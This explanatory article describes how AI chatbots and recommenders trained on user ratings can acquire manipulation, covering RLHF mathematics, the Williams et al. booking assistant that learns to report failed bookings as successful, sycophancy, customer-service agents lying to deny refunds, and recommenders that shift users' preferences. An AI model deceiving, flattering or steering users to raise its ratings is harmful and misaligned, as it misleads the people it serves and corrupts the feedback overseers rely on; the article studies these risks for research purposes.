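# Manipulation that emerges when AI systems are optimized for user feedback

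## What does it mean for manipulation to emerge from user feedback?

Emergent manipulation is manipulation that an AI system acquires because it raised the system's reward in training or helped it win a comparison with other versions, without anyone instructing it to manipulate. For example, a chatbot might book flights through a software tool that customers cannot see. When the tool fails, customers who are told about the error give the chatbot low ratings. After some rounds of training on those ratings, it starts telling customers that failed bookings went through. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced this behavior with simulated customers by training for higher ratings, without asking for false confirmations.

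### How a chatbot learns from scores

A chatbot starts as a large language model, a program that developers train on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a pretrained model continuing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplied the right name, then went on to executive orders, plant breeders' rights and facts about the calendar. Developers turn such a model into a usable assistant through further steps, collectively called post-training.

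Post-training usually begins with imitation of good example answers, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores given to its own responses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates each one, and an update to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Over many repetitions, the model's habits shift toward whatever scores well. The score doesn't indicate why a response earned it, so a comforting falsehood is reinforced as much as a clear answer with the same rating.

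Training involves too many responses for people to rate them all, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict the rating a person would give. In the classic method, people compare two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give each response a number r such that the predicted probability of a person preferring A to B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). This probability is one half when the numbers are equal and approaches 0 or 1 as the gap between them grows. A thumbs up or a heart applies to a single response, so a reward model trained on these reactions estimates the probability that a response will receive one.

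Developers then train the chatbot using these predictions as the reward. A common goal is to maximize the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π‖π₀), where x is the prompt, y the response, r(x, y) the predicted reward, π the model in training and π₀ the model it started as. KL measures how far the two models' outputs have drifted apart, and β sets how heavily the goal penalizes that drift. When β is low, optimization pressure is strong, and training can change the model a lot to increase the reward. Developers include the penalty because the reward is, as Lambert puts it, at best a proxy for what they want.

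This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is now only one part of post-training. Much recent training scores models on things a computer can check, such as the answer to a mathematics problem. Models can cheat on those scores too, but not by influencing a scorer's beliefs or mood. Manipulation requires the score to come from a person or a model standing in for one.

### Annotators and users

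It matters a good deal who that person is. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the model that established the standard recipe. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), these annotators had passed a screening test that included spotting harmful outputs. They worked from detailed written instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. This kind of labor is expensive, and Lambert puts the cost of a smaller data contract at roughly $500,000.

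Users give feedback without being paid. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, lists several kinds: thumbs up or down, heart reactions, whether the user continues the conversation, the mood of the next message, and whether the user returns the following day. Most messages get no explicit reaction, but a popular product has so much traffic that the few reactions add up. Some methods don't use ratings at all. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), for example, describes training a model directly on people's follow-up messages, without a reward model, so a user who merely corrects a misunderstanding has supplied training data.

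Companies have reasons besides cost to train on user feedback. Williams and colleagues add that it allows continuous training, could help tailor the assistant to each person, and fits a company's commercial interest in satisfied customers who use the product more. Han and colleagues also argue, reasonably, that annotators who follow a rulebook may not share the priorities of everyday users. They looked for a signal that correlates with long-term satisfaction, using measures such as retention, the share of users who return after a set time. A company that trains on such a signal indirectly trains on whether people come back.

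User feedback is gameable, meaning that a system can raise it by harmful means, such as flattery or a lie the user cannot check. People rate on the spot, before bad advice has had time to go wrong. Often they cannot see what the system did, as with the failed booking, and some like to hear that they are right. Paid annotators have these weaknesses too. Lambert lists sycophancy among the biases in their data, meaning telling people what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. Users who rate a chatbot both write the prompt and grade the answer, and Lambert raises an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the same person should do both.

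Another difference, perhaps the most important, is that a model can have more information about a user than about an annotator. Unless annotators hold the conversation themselves, the model generally has no information about the one who will grade it, so Williams and colleagues reason that training can reward only tactics that work on annotators in general. A user may have mentioned worries, politics and habits during the conversation, and training can make the model's behavior depend on those details.

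### Training, selection and memory

Training on feedback changes the model's weights, and every user then gets the changed model. A company can also leave feedback out of training and use it only to choose between finished versions. Companies usually do this with an A/B test, in which they randomly give users different versions of a product and compare the results. OpenAI describes running small A/B tests before a launch and looking at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

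Suppose two candidate models differ in many accidental ways, and one is slightly more flattering. If flattery improves the metrics, that version ships and becomes the starting point for the next round. Choosing between two candidates conveys at most one bit of information, so a single choice shapes a model much less precisely than training does. But it can select for outcomes that training handles badly. Han and colleagues caution that very long-term signals such as retention are hard for a reward model to capture, whereas a company running an A/B test can wait and count who returns. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) raises a similar worry about recommender systems, which pick posts and videos for a feed. Even if each model trains only on short-term metrics, repeated retraining and tuning by a company that watches its profits might favor manipulative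 strategies that are profitable over the long term.

A memory system optimizes for an individual user's feedback when it keeps or drops memories according to how that user reacts, but not when it simply records that someone is vegetarian. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes software that scores the user's next message for signs of satisfaction or complaint. The software moves the user's profile toward the memories the assistant had just used if the score is above that user's running average, and away from them if it is below. This is meant to spare people from repeating their preferences, but a taste for flattery is also a preference, and the update rule treats it the same way as a taste for short answers. Williams and colleagues suggest that users could in this way, even inadvertently, train a chatbot into harmful behavior that appears only with their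 own profile. Tests that use a fresh account would not reveal this behavior.

### Four criteria for manipulation

Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation even between people. Carroll and colleagues identify four criteria that a definition for machines might use: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They do not claim to settle the definition.

A system has an incentive for a behavior if the behavior would increase its reward during training. One way to look for incentives is to draw a causal influence diagram, which has nodes for the system's decisions, relevant facts about the world and the reward. If a path runs from a decision to the reward through the user's state of mind, the system has an incentive to influence that state of mind. For the booking assistant, the path runs from its message to the customer's belief about the booking to the rating. This is probably the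 easiest criterion to apply to a trained model, since the developers know what they rewarded. But an incentive alone proves little, because a model may never discover the behavior that would increase its reward, and it can also pick up manipulative phrasing from novels and web pages during pretraining, without any feedback.

Intent is much harder to establish. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent when one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective, and they stress that this is not a claim about minds or moral status. The purpose is to separate a systematic pattern from a fluke, a distinction that *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) also relies on. Formal versions of the criterion depend on whether the system had alternatives and whether its choice was at least as good as any of them according to its own model of the world, but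 nobody can simply read that model off a language model's weights. A more practical test, which draws on work by Kenton and colleagues, is whether the system would adapt if its actions had different effects. For the booking assistant, this means retraining it with customers who reward honest error reports and checking whether it stops giving false confirmations.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change their behavior, beliefs or preferences. Asking people whether they noticed is an unreliable measure, because the question itself can prompt them to say yes, and the system's designers may not understand its tactics either. Some researchers still treat covertness as central to manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user. This definition fits a chatbot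 with secret instructions to sell something, but it fits the booking assistant less well, because the customer can see the thumbs buttons and just can't see how past ratings shaped the answer. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* accepts covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation but warns against tying the two too closely.

Harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. That comparison is easy for a customer who turns up at the airport without a ticket, but not for someone whose political views have drifted over a year of conversations, because people change anyway and choosing a baseline requires judging which changes are bad. Dropping the harm criterion and counting all intentional influence as manipulation would include far too much. Carroll and colleagues mention software that orders mathematics exercises, which would be useless if it did not change what students believe.

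Intent and harm are therefore the two criteria most likely to stall an investigation. The concept of emergent manipulation avoids part of the difficulty with intent because it depends on how the behavior arose, and an experiment can test whether feedback produced it. The concept does not reduce the difficulty with harm.

The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems, and the ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation, according to the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*. The guidelines' examples include a system that acquires manipulative techniques by gaming reinforcement learning from human feedback. Merely incidental behavior falls outside the ban if the provider took appropriate precautions. The guidelines are non-binding, according to the accompanying notice, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence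 (AI) practices* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* emphasizes that the threshold is high, since the harm must be significant. A false booking confirmation might not meet it.

### Sycophancy, deception and persuasion

Sycophancy is the concept most closely related to manipulation, and an obvious way to earn a good rating. The two overlap but are not the same. A user may recognize flattery and enjoy it anyway, in which case little is covert, and a chatbot can manipulate by unpleasant means, such as making someone feel guilty about leaving. Sycophancy is also hard to define. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found that research does not clearly distinguish it from personalization, and that none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic.

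Deception means intentionally causing someone to believe something the deceiver thinks is false. Carroll and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation, because manipulation can also work through true statements. For example, someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you accurately about recent crashes.

Persuasion differs from both in what the person being influenced knows and accepts. On the same account, people are persuaded if they know about the influence and meaningfully assent to it, and coerced if they know about it but do not assent. The boundary is not always clear. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs tell most smokers nothing new and appeal to emotion, yet few people would call them manipulative. A person can also ask for influence in advance, for example by telling a recommender system to get them interested in mathematics.

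## Why can a study of a fixed, prompted model not show it?

Most studies of AI manipulation use a fixed, prompted model, meaning that its weights stay the same and written instructions set its behavior. For example, researchers might tell the model to steer people toward a bad purchase and count how many change their minds. This can show what the model can do and how people respond. But emergent manipulation develops when feedback changes a model, and no feedback reaches the model in these studies. The instructions also give the model a goal that nobody specifies when manipulation emerges from feedback.

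How much this matters depends on how strong the incentive to manipulate is and how far training can act on it.

### Why it pays to influence the rater

A user's rating depends on the response and on what the user believes, feels and knows when rating it. The response can change all of these before the user gives the rating. A chatbot can therefore get a better rating either by answering better or by influencing the user so that the answer looks better.

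Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a mole looks dangerous. An honest answer, that a doctor should examine it, leaves the person worried. A confident "it's nothing" relieves the person, who then gives a thumbs up. The rating is sincere, but the chatbot has just changed what the person believes, and the person can't yet find out whether it is true.

Williams and colleagues attribute the problem to reinforcement learning itself, because maximizing a signal creates an incentive to influence its source by any available means. They expect the problem to arise with any training method, since it comes from imperfect feedback rather than a flaw in one algorithm. A different algorithm gave similar results in their preliminary experiments. They list four reasons why feedback can be gamed.

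Three of them came up earlier: people like validation, give ratings before the consequences arrive, and often cannot see what the system did. A chatbot can exploit the liking for validation without changing anyone's mind. It only has to work out the user's opinion, which is often plain from the question. Williams and colleagues also mention malicious ratings, from people who reward harmful replies because they want the system to produce more of them. Nobody has deceived these raters, so this is closer to sabotage than to manipulation, but the system may then behave the same way with other users.

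Some of these weaknesses affect every user, since even a careful customer cannot see a hidden booking tool, but others affect only people who prefer validation to an uncomfortable truth. Ignoring ratings from gullible users would therefore not prevent false booking confirmations. When only some users give gameable feedback, a model gets the most reward by telling them apart from the rest, and the experiments by Williams and colleagues suggest that it can learn to.

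### Preferences that a system can change

The usual mathematics of reinforcement learning leaves all this out. It describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states of the world, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward function that gives each move a number. The system looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. The reward function never changes, so if it represents a person's preferences, those preferences are fixed in the model too.

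In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues drop this assumption. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has a state of the world, s, and a cognitive state of the person, θ, which includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action a can change both, and T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that it leads to s′ and θ′. The reward for a step is R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same person can value the same step differently in different cognitive states.

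Their main example is a user called Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. He evaluates the first one a system shows him at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who evaluates each further exposure at +100. If inaction counts as zero, the running total is −100 after one step, zero after two and +100 after three. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's evaluations, each made in his cognitive state at the time, will therefore convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a simple class of cases in which a person can change once and never change back. If the average reward available after the change is higher than any available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

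A myopic system, which considers only the immediate response, avoids this if Bob evaluates the first exposure with his original preferences. But if he evaluates it afterwards, as a conspiracy theorist, the exposure earns +100 at once, and even a myopic system has a reason to convert him. Carroll and colleagues consider standard RLHF similar to this second case, because people compare responses after reading them. Users also give a thumbs up after reading a response.

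A short planning horizon can even create incentives that a long one would remove. Clickbait gets a good immediate reaction but lowers the user's trust in later recommendations, so only a system that takes later steps into account has a reason to avoid it. A long horizon, though, gives slower forms of influence time to work, so no choice of horizon reliably removes the incentive to influence people.

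Under the framework, a system influences a person if the person's cognitive state develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. Both a good teacher and a conspiracy website meet this definition. The system has an incentive to influence the person if every optimal policy does so. The numbers don't determine whether the influence is desirable, since Carroll and colleagues can keep the structure of Bob's example and make the influence look desirable by changing the story. They compare eight possible objectives for a system whose user's cognitive state can change. Each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that inaction is often the only optimal behavior.

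These are small examples involving systems that find the best policy, so they show that an incentive exists but not that a chatbot would act on it. That depends on how training changes the chatbot's replies.

### How training can make a rare reply common

If training fully achieved the goal given earlier, the highest average reward minus β times the KL penalty, the probability of each response y to a prompt x would be:

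π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π₀ is the starting model, r is the reward, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β). At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another no longer helps, so r − β · log(π/π₀) must be equal for all responses. Rearranging that condition gives the formula. Only differences in reward matter. If one response's reward is d higher than another's, training multiplies its odds against the other by exp(d/β).

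An example with invented numbers shows how large this factor can be. Suppose the starting model gives a manipulative reply to a certain prompt once in 100,000 times. A tester who samples 1,000 replies has about a 1% chance of seeing it, and would need about 300,000 samples for a 95% chance. Suppose also that the manipulative reply's reward is 1 higher than that of every other reply. In the usual reward model, this means people would prefer it to another reply about 73% of the time, a clear but not overwhelming preference.

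With β = 0.1, the reply's weight grows by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Its old probability of 0.00001 becomes a weight of 0.22, against a weight of about 1 for all other replies together, and 0.22 divided by 1.22 is 18%. A reply that the tester would almost certainly have missed now appears about once in every six conversations. The result is very sensitive to β:

| β | Growth in weight | Share of replies after training | Chance of appearing in 1,000 samples after training |
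|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 0.003% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 148 times | 0.15% | 77% |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 times | 18% | almost certain |
| 0.05 | about 485 million times | 99.98% | almost certain |

The test before training gives the same reassuring result in every row, because neither β nor the reward plays any part in it.

Real training may not reach this optimum. Developers may stop early, and a language model cannot adjust the probability of each reply independently of the others. More fundamentally, training cannot reinforce a reply that the model never samples. If a training run sampled the prompt in the example 10,000 times, the manipulative reply would have only about a 10% chance of appearing even once.

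This protection is weaker than it looks. A model trains on many similar prompts, and a tactic that succeeds on one can spread to others. Manipulation can also develop in small steps. Answers slightly rosier than usual are not rare, and if they earn slightly better ratings, training makes them more common and brings still rosier ones within reach. The experiments by Williams and colleagues fit this explanation. Their training method found better-rewarded replies only by random sampling, and their starting model had been through safety training and behaved acceptably in nearly all their settings. Harmful behavior still appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. They suggest that the method was good at learning how subtle changes to harmless replies could raise the reward.

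### Testing for rare behavior

Better testing can reduce the sampling problem for a model that stays the same. A model may behave well in a small test and then cause harm when it answers billions of requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by estimating how likely each query is to produce an unwanted behavior. The highest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, so the researchers can extrapolate from a small test to as many as 1,000 times more queries. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists several newer methods for estimating rare events, and notes that simply running a model in realistic conversations has limited statistical resolution when the behavior is rare enough.

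However, such a forecast concerns heavier use of the same model. It could correctly estimate that the starting model in the example gives the manipulative reply 1 time in 100,000 and still fail to predict the 18%. Predicting that would also require knowing how much reward the reply receives.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how the two pieces of information fit together. They define sycophancy narrowly, as agreement with a user's false belief, and use the same formula, except that their β is the inverse of the one here. They prove that, for any behavior, training to the optimum makes it more common exactly when the behavior has a positive covariance with exp(reward/β) among the starting model's replies. This means that the replies that show the behavior have a higher average value of exp(reward/β) than those that don't.

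When optimization pressure is weak, only average rewards matter, so sycophancy rises if agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones. Under strong pressure, the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores, so a few agreeing replies with extremely high rewards can increase sycophancy even if corrections score higher on average. A developer who checks only that corrections have the higher average could miss this increase.

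The size of the change also depends on p(1 − p), where p is the starting model's rate of the behavior. Shapira and colleagues point out that the effect nearly disappears when the model is confident enough in its own knowledge that the user's opinion doesn't change its answer. But in the example above, p(1 − p) is only about 1 in 100,000, and at β = 0.1 the exponential more than offsets this.

They also tested the theory on factual questions with a user's mistaken belief added. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. They then increased optimization pressure by sampling more replies from a model and keeping only the one with the highest score. Sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favored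 agreement and fell on the others, so the gap in reward predicted the direction of the change. The model's weights stayed fixed in this test, but the researchers used a reward to select its replies, and studies of fixed, prompted models normally leave the reward out.

The theory assumes that the reward model has unlimited data and that training reaches the exact optimum. Agreeing with a factual error is also fairly mild compared with changing what someone wants. But Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if raters favor agreement partly because they share the mistake in the prompt, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as happens with user feedback. They don't test this in the paper.

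### What researchers do with fixed models

Some studies of fixed models look a lot like studies of training. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 233 participants. They were given scenarios such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked with an assistant based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. Some had a neutral assistant. For the others, the assistant had hidden instructions to promote a particular harmful option, and in one group it also had a list of psychological tactics.

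In the emotional scenarios, participants shifted to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the plain manipulative assistant and 41.5% with the one with the tactics, compared with 12.8% for the neutral one. In the financial scenarios, the rate was about 60% for both manipulative assistants. The paper reports the neutral assistant's rate as 35.8% in the abstract but 28.3% in the results, though the difference is large either way. The scenarios were hypothetical and participants knew they were in an experiment, so the effect on real purchases could be quite different.

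The hidden instructions offered the model 100 points for getting the participant to choose the target option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. These points resembled a reward, but they were only text in the prompt. No score updated the model, so it could not learn which tactics worked on one participant and use them on the next.

The manipulation also had a different aim from the kind that user feedback would reinforce. Sabour and colleagues tested whether the assistant could persuade people to choose a bad option, and separately recorded whether people found it helpful. In the financial scenarios, 97.5% of participants found the neutral assistant helpful, against 86.8% for the plain manipulative one and 78.9% for the one with the tactics. Training on those judgments would, if anything, have reduced this kind of manipulation. Training on user feedback reinforces manipulation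 that improves users' ratings, and researchers can't learn what that would look like by instructing a model to push a product.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study from Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India. The topics were public policy, investments and health supplements. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques in pursuit of a hidden goal. In another, they gave it the hidden goal but told it not to deceive people or make up information. A control group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model.

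In the policy conversations, the researchers checked the model's replies for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when it was given only the hidden goal. The two conditions did not differ significantly in their effect on people's policy views or willingness to act, though both had more effect than the cards on several measures. Across the project, the frequency of cues did not consistently predict how much people changed. The 8.8% figure is probably more relevant to emergent manipulation because nobody had asked for the cues, but the researchers still supplied the goal.

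Other studies use no human participants, which makes it possible to compare many models. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote 660 prompts designed to provoke "dark patterns," design tricks that work against the user's intentions. They gave the prompts to 14 models and had three other language models judge the replies. On average, 48% of replies contained the dark pattern being tested, and the averages for individual models ranged from 30% to 61%. Kran and colleagues classed attempts to foster a false sense of friendship as "user retention," though they did not measure whether users came back. User retention appeared in 77% of the relevant replies, and sycophancy in 13%.

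Because the prompts were adversarial, these percentages are not estimates of how often dark patterns occur in ordinary use. Kran and colleagues also took only one reply per prompt, at temperature 0, which makes the model choose the most likely next piece of text at every step. This makes the results easier to reproduce but hides rare replies almost completely. The 1-in-100,000 reply from the example would not appear even if they repeated the prompt a million times.

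*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses longer conversations. It has 1,000 four-turn scenarios in which GPT-4o plays a user with assigned vulnerabilities and the tested model plays an assistant with a hidden "pressure prompt" that sets its main objective. GPT-4o also scores each conversation for 15 manipulation strategies. Across 13 models, stronger manipulation went with weaker resistance in the simulated user, with a correlation of about −0.89. This is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because GPT-4o both played the user and graded the manipulation and the resistance. The researchers also caution that simulated users may not capture the irrationality and resistance of real ones.

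Yue and colleagues also varied the hidden objective for two of the models. When they told DeepSeek-V3.2 to achieve a particular outcome, such as keeping the conversation going or making the user more dependent, its scores for encouraging dependency and for emotional blackmail rose, and the simulated user's resistance fell. Instructions to respect the user's autonomy lowered both scores and raised resistance. With GPT-5.4, neither set of instructions had much effect on the user's resistance. Yue and colleagues attribute this to stronger alignment, and they may be right, but comparing two finished models from different companies can't isolate which part of their training made the difference.

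### Instructions and incentives

A prompt can also contain an incentive to deceive without an instruction to do so. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) compares these two kinds of prompt. In its benchmark, KnownLieBench, 18 models act as customer-service agents in eight areas, including refunds, health insurance and debt collection. Before each conversation, the model answers a neutral question about what the company's policy entitles the customer to. The main analysis counts only cases where the model answers correctly, so a later false denial is unlikely to be due to ignorance.

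In one condition, the agent's private instructions described pressure to avoid paying, for example that a cash refund would count against its performance, but didn't mention lying. The models deceived the simulated customer in about 24–25% of these cases. In another condition, the agent was instructed to deny the refund and invent a plausible reason, and the models deceived the customer in about 69% of cases. In a control condition with neither the pressure nor the instruction to lie, none of the rates reported for individual models exceeded 2.1%.

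The gap between lying under the incentive and under instruction varied greatly between models. With customers who started out distrustful, Gemini-2.5-Flash lied in 9% of cases under the incentive and 88% under instruction, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in 53% and 86%. GPT-5.5 did not lie in either condition. Testing only with instructions would have made Gemini and DeepSeek look about equally deceptive, so how readily a model deceives on request is a poor guide to what it does when deception is useful but not requested. The instructed prompt also included worked examples of lies, which may explain some of the gap.

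The paper calls deception under an incentive "emergent," but in a different sense from the one used here. The incentive is a sentence in the prompt, and deleting it can make the behavior disappear. A tendency that training has built into the weights needs no such sentence, and reading the prompt will not reveal it.

An appendix to the same paper comes closer to testing for emergent manipulation, because it trains a model. The researchers rewarded Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, for outcomes that favored the company or for lying. Before training, the model already lied in about half of the cases under the incentive. Training raised this by at most eight percentage points, and none of the increases was statistically clear. So a reward for bad behavior does not automatically produce much more of it. But the training was brief and adjusted only a small set of added weights, and only about 10%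 of the model's initial conversations reached the outcome that the company preferred. The rewards came from the case's outcome or a judge model, not from the customer. The researchers caution that other training setups might well produce an increase.

### How far does the objection go?

A study of a fixed model describes only one checkpoint, a saved version of the model at one point in its training. This limit matters most for products that companies keep retraining. The results may still be a decent guide to the next version as long as the developer's methods stay the same, since Kran and colleagues found that models from the same developer tended to have similar rates of dark patterns. The prediction becomes unreliable when the reward changes, for example when a company starts to train on thumbs-up ratings.

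Such a study often also lacks the cues that trigger a learned behavior, though this depends on the design. In DarkBench, the model sees a single message from a stranger, so a chatbot that has learned to flatter only people who seem dependent on it may not flatter anyone in the test. Other studies include more cues. Sabour and colleagues gave the assistant each participant's personality scores, and the agents in KnownLieBench have tools and customer records. A researcher can put almost any cue into a prompt, but it is hard to know which one to include, because training may have tied the behavior to details that no tester would think of. The manipulative models that Williams and colleagues trained often did no worse than the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

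A study of a fixed model can observe this kind of manipulation whenever the developer has already trained the model on user feedback, because the results of that training are in the weights. In the illustrative example with β = 0.1, a tester who sampled ten replies after training would have about an 86% chance of seeing the manipulative one. Training experiments also depend on testing fixed models. Williams and colleagues found manipulative behaviors by testing checkpoints, each of which was fixed during the test.

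Studying a single checkpoint can't show what caused its behavior. A commercial chatbot has learned from books and web pages, from annotators, from rules its developer wrote and perhaps from users. In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, even the neutral assistant sometimes left people favoring a worse option than before. The researchers suggest that biases in GPT-4o may have contributed, but their design can't show whether any of those biases came from user ratings. To attribute a behavior to feedback, researchers need to compare the model with a version that did not receive the feedback.

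Telling a model to manipulate people can also hide the effect of training, even if the researcher has the right checkpoint. Suppose that training on user feedback raises the rate at which a model deceives people without being told to from 2% to 10%. If the model deceives people 88% of the time when told to, both before and after training, a study that uses this instruction will find no difference.

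Studies that instruct a model to manipulate are useful for other purposes. A company or a scammer can write a manipulative prompt without training a model, and the trials with human participants are good evidence that this could work. Sabour and colleagues found that a hidden goal was about as effective as a hidden goal plus a list of expert tactics, which suggests that a scammer would not need much skill. Benchmarks also let developers compare models under identical conditions and notice when a new version does worse.

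These studies also provide some evidence about the conditions for emergent manipulation. They show that current models can produce manipulative replies, so training would have something to reinforce, although how often models manipulate when instructed to is not an estimate of how often they do so without instruction. They also show that conversations with a chatbot can change what people believe and choose, which is necessary for a model to have an incentive to manipulate. If the number of manipulative cues is a poor predictor of the effect on people, as Akbulut and colleagues found, then counting cues may be a poor way to detect manipulation learned from feedback. Training on ratings reinforces any tactic that raises them, including tactics missing from the list of cues.

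## What did recommender systems show about shaping preferences?

Before chatbots were widely used, researchers studied the incentive of recommender systems to change people's preferences. A recommender is a simpler test case than a chatbot because it only picks from existing posts, articles or videos, and the user either engages or doesn't. Researchers can simulate such a user completely, let an algorithm learn from the simulated clicks, and see whether the user's preferences change. They can also run experiments on real feeds, which billions of people use.

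### Serving a taste or changing it

A recommender can get more clicks by learning what a user likes, or by changing what the user likes into something easier to supply. The number of clicks doesn't show which of these happened. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, because there may be more content for them or because a strong preference may produce more engagement than a weak one.

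Suppose a user clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones. Each right-wing article annoys the user and raises the chance of a click on later left-wing articles by a tenth of its current value, up to a maximum of 75%. A system that recommends 30 left-wing articles gets 12 clicks on average. A system that starts with seven right-wing articles gets only 0.7 clicks from them on average, but they raise the chance of a click on each left-wing article to 75%, so the remaining 23 left-wing articles get about 17 clicks. The total is about 18 clicks, 50% more than the first system gets.

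The seven articles were bad recommendations for the user's original tastes, and they improved later results only by changing those tastes. As with Bob and the conspiracy theories, accepting the early loss makes sense only for a system that plans ahead.

### Selection can reveal a hidden incentive

A developer might therefore train the system only on immediate clicks. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed how this can fail. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. For example, inflammatory articles on a news site might drive moderate readers away or change what readers want to read. Either change could make clicks easier to predict.

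Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a learner would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training. Training on immediate reward can hide the incentive to change users. But changing users would still improve performance, so another part of the development process may respond to the incentive.

One of their tests uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays each round against its own previous move:

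| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting raises the reward in the current round by 1/2 and lowers it in the next by 1, whatever the previous move was. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per round, and one that always defects earns −1/2. A myopic learner should still defect, and doing so counts as passing the test. A learner that cooperates gives up reward now to improve its own later circumstances, as the system in the previous example did with the seven right-wing articles. Ordinary myopic learners almost always passed.

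The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each learner still updates only on immediate reward. But a learner that happens to cooperate creates better circumstances for itself, so it scores well and the outer loop copies it. Learners often failed the test in large populations, which are more likely to include an unusually cooperative learner. Failures became more common as population size and the frequency of selection increased.

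Training can reveal the incentive even when it doesn't optimize for long-term results. Some learners failed even when selection took place after every round. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, also failed, although it counted only immediate reward and had no outer loop. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. A learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so cooperation tends to coincide with good rewards and looks better than it is.

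The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through different copies of the environment, so if one learner improves its circumstances, the next one gets the benefit. This reduced failures to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, but with ten learners and selection after every round, up to 20% of moves were still cooperative.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. In the simulation, users become more interested in the topic of the top article, and those who like that article use the service more. When the recommenders were selected from a group of 20 for accurate click predictions, the predictions improved faster, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. The remedy, context swapping, did not work in this test, which resembled a real product more closely than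 the others did.

Companies also run an outer loop when they use A/B tests to choose between ranking algorithms or chatbot versions. An A/B test usually keeps each user on the same version throughout, so a version that makes its users easier to satisfy benefits from that change, the opposite of what happens with context swapping. But a company chooses among far fewer versions than population-based training does, so the effect is probably weaker.

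### Polarize first, satisfy later

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023; first posted in 2021) studies recommenders that do plan ahead. It begins with a causal influence diagram, the kind described earlier for the booking assistant. Two students might click on the same three articles about student politics, one because she is interested in politics and the other because his friends are in the photos. The recommender has identical records for both, but an article on national politics will probably appeal only to the first. The diagram therefore needs a node for the user's actual preferences, which the recommender never observes. A path runs from each recommendation to the user's later preferences, then to later clicks and the reward.

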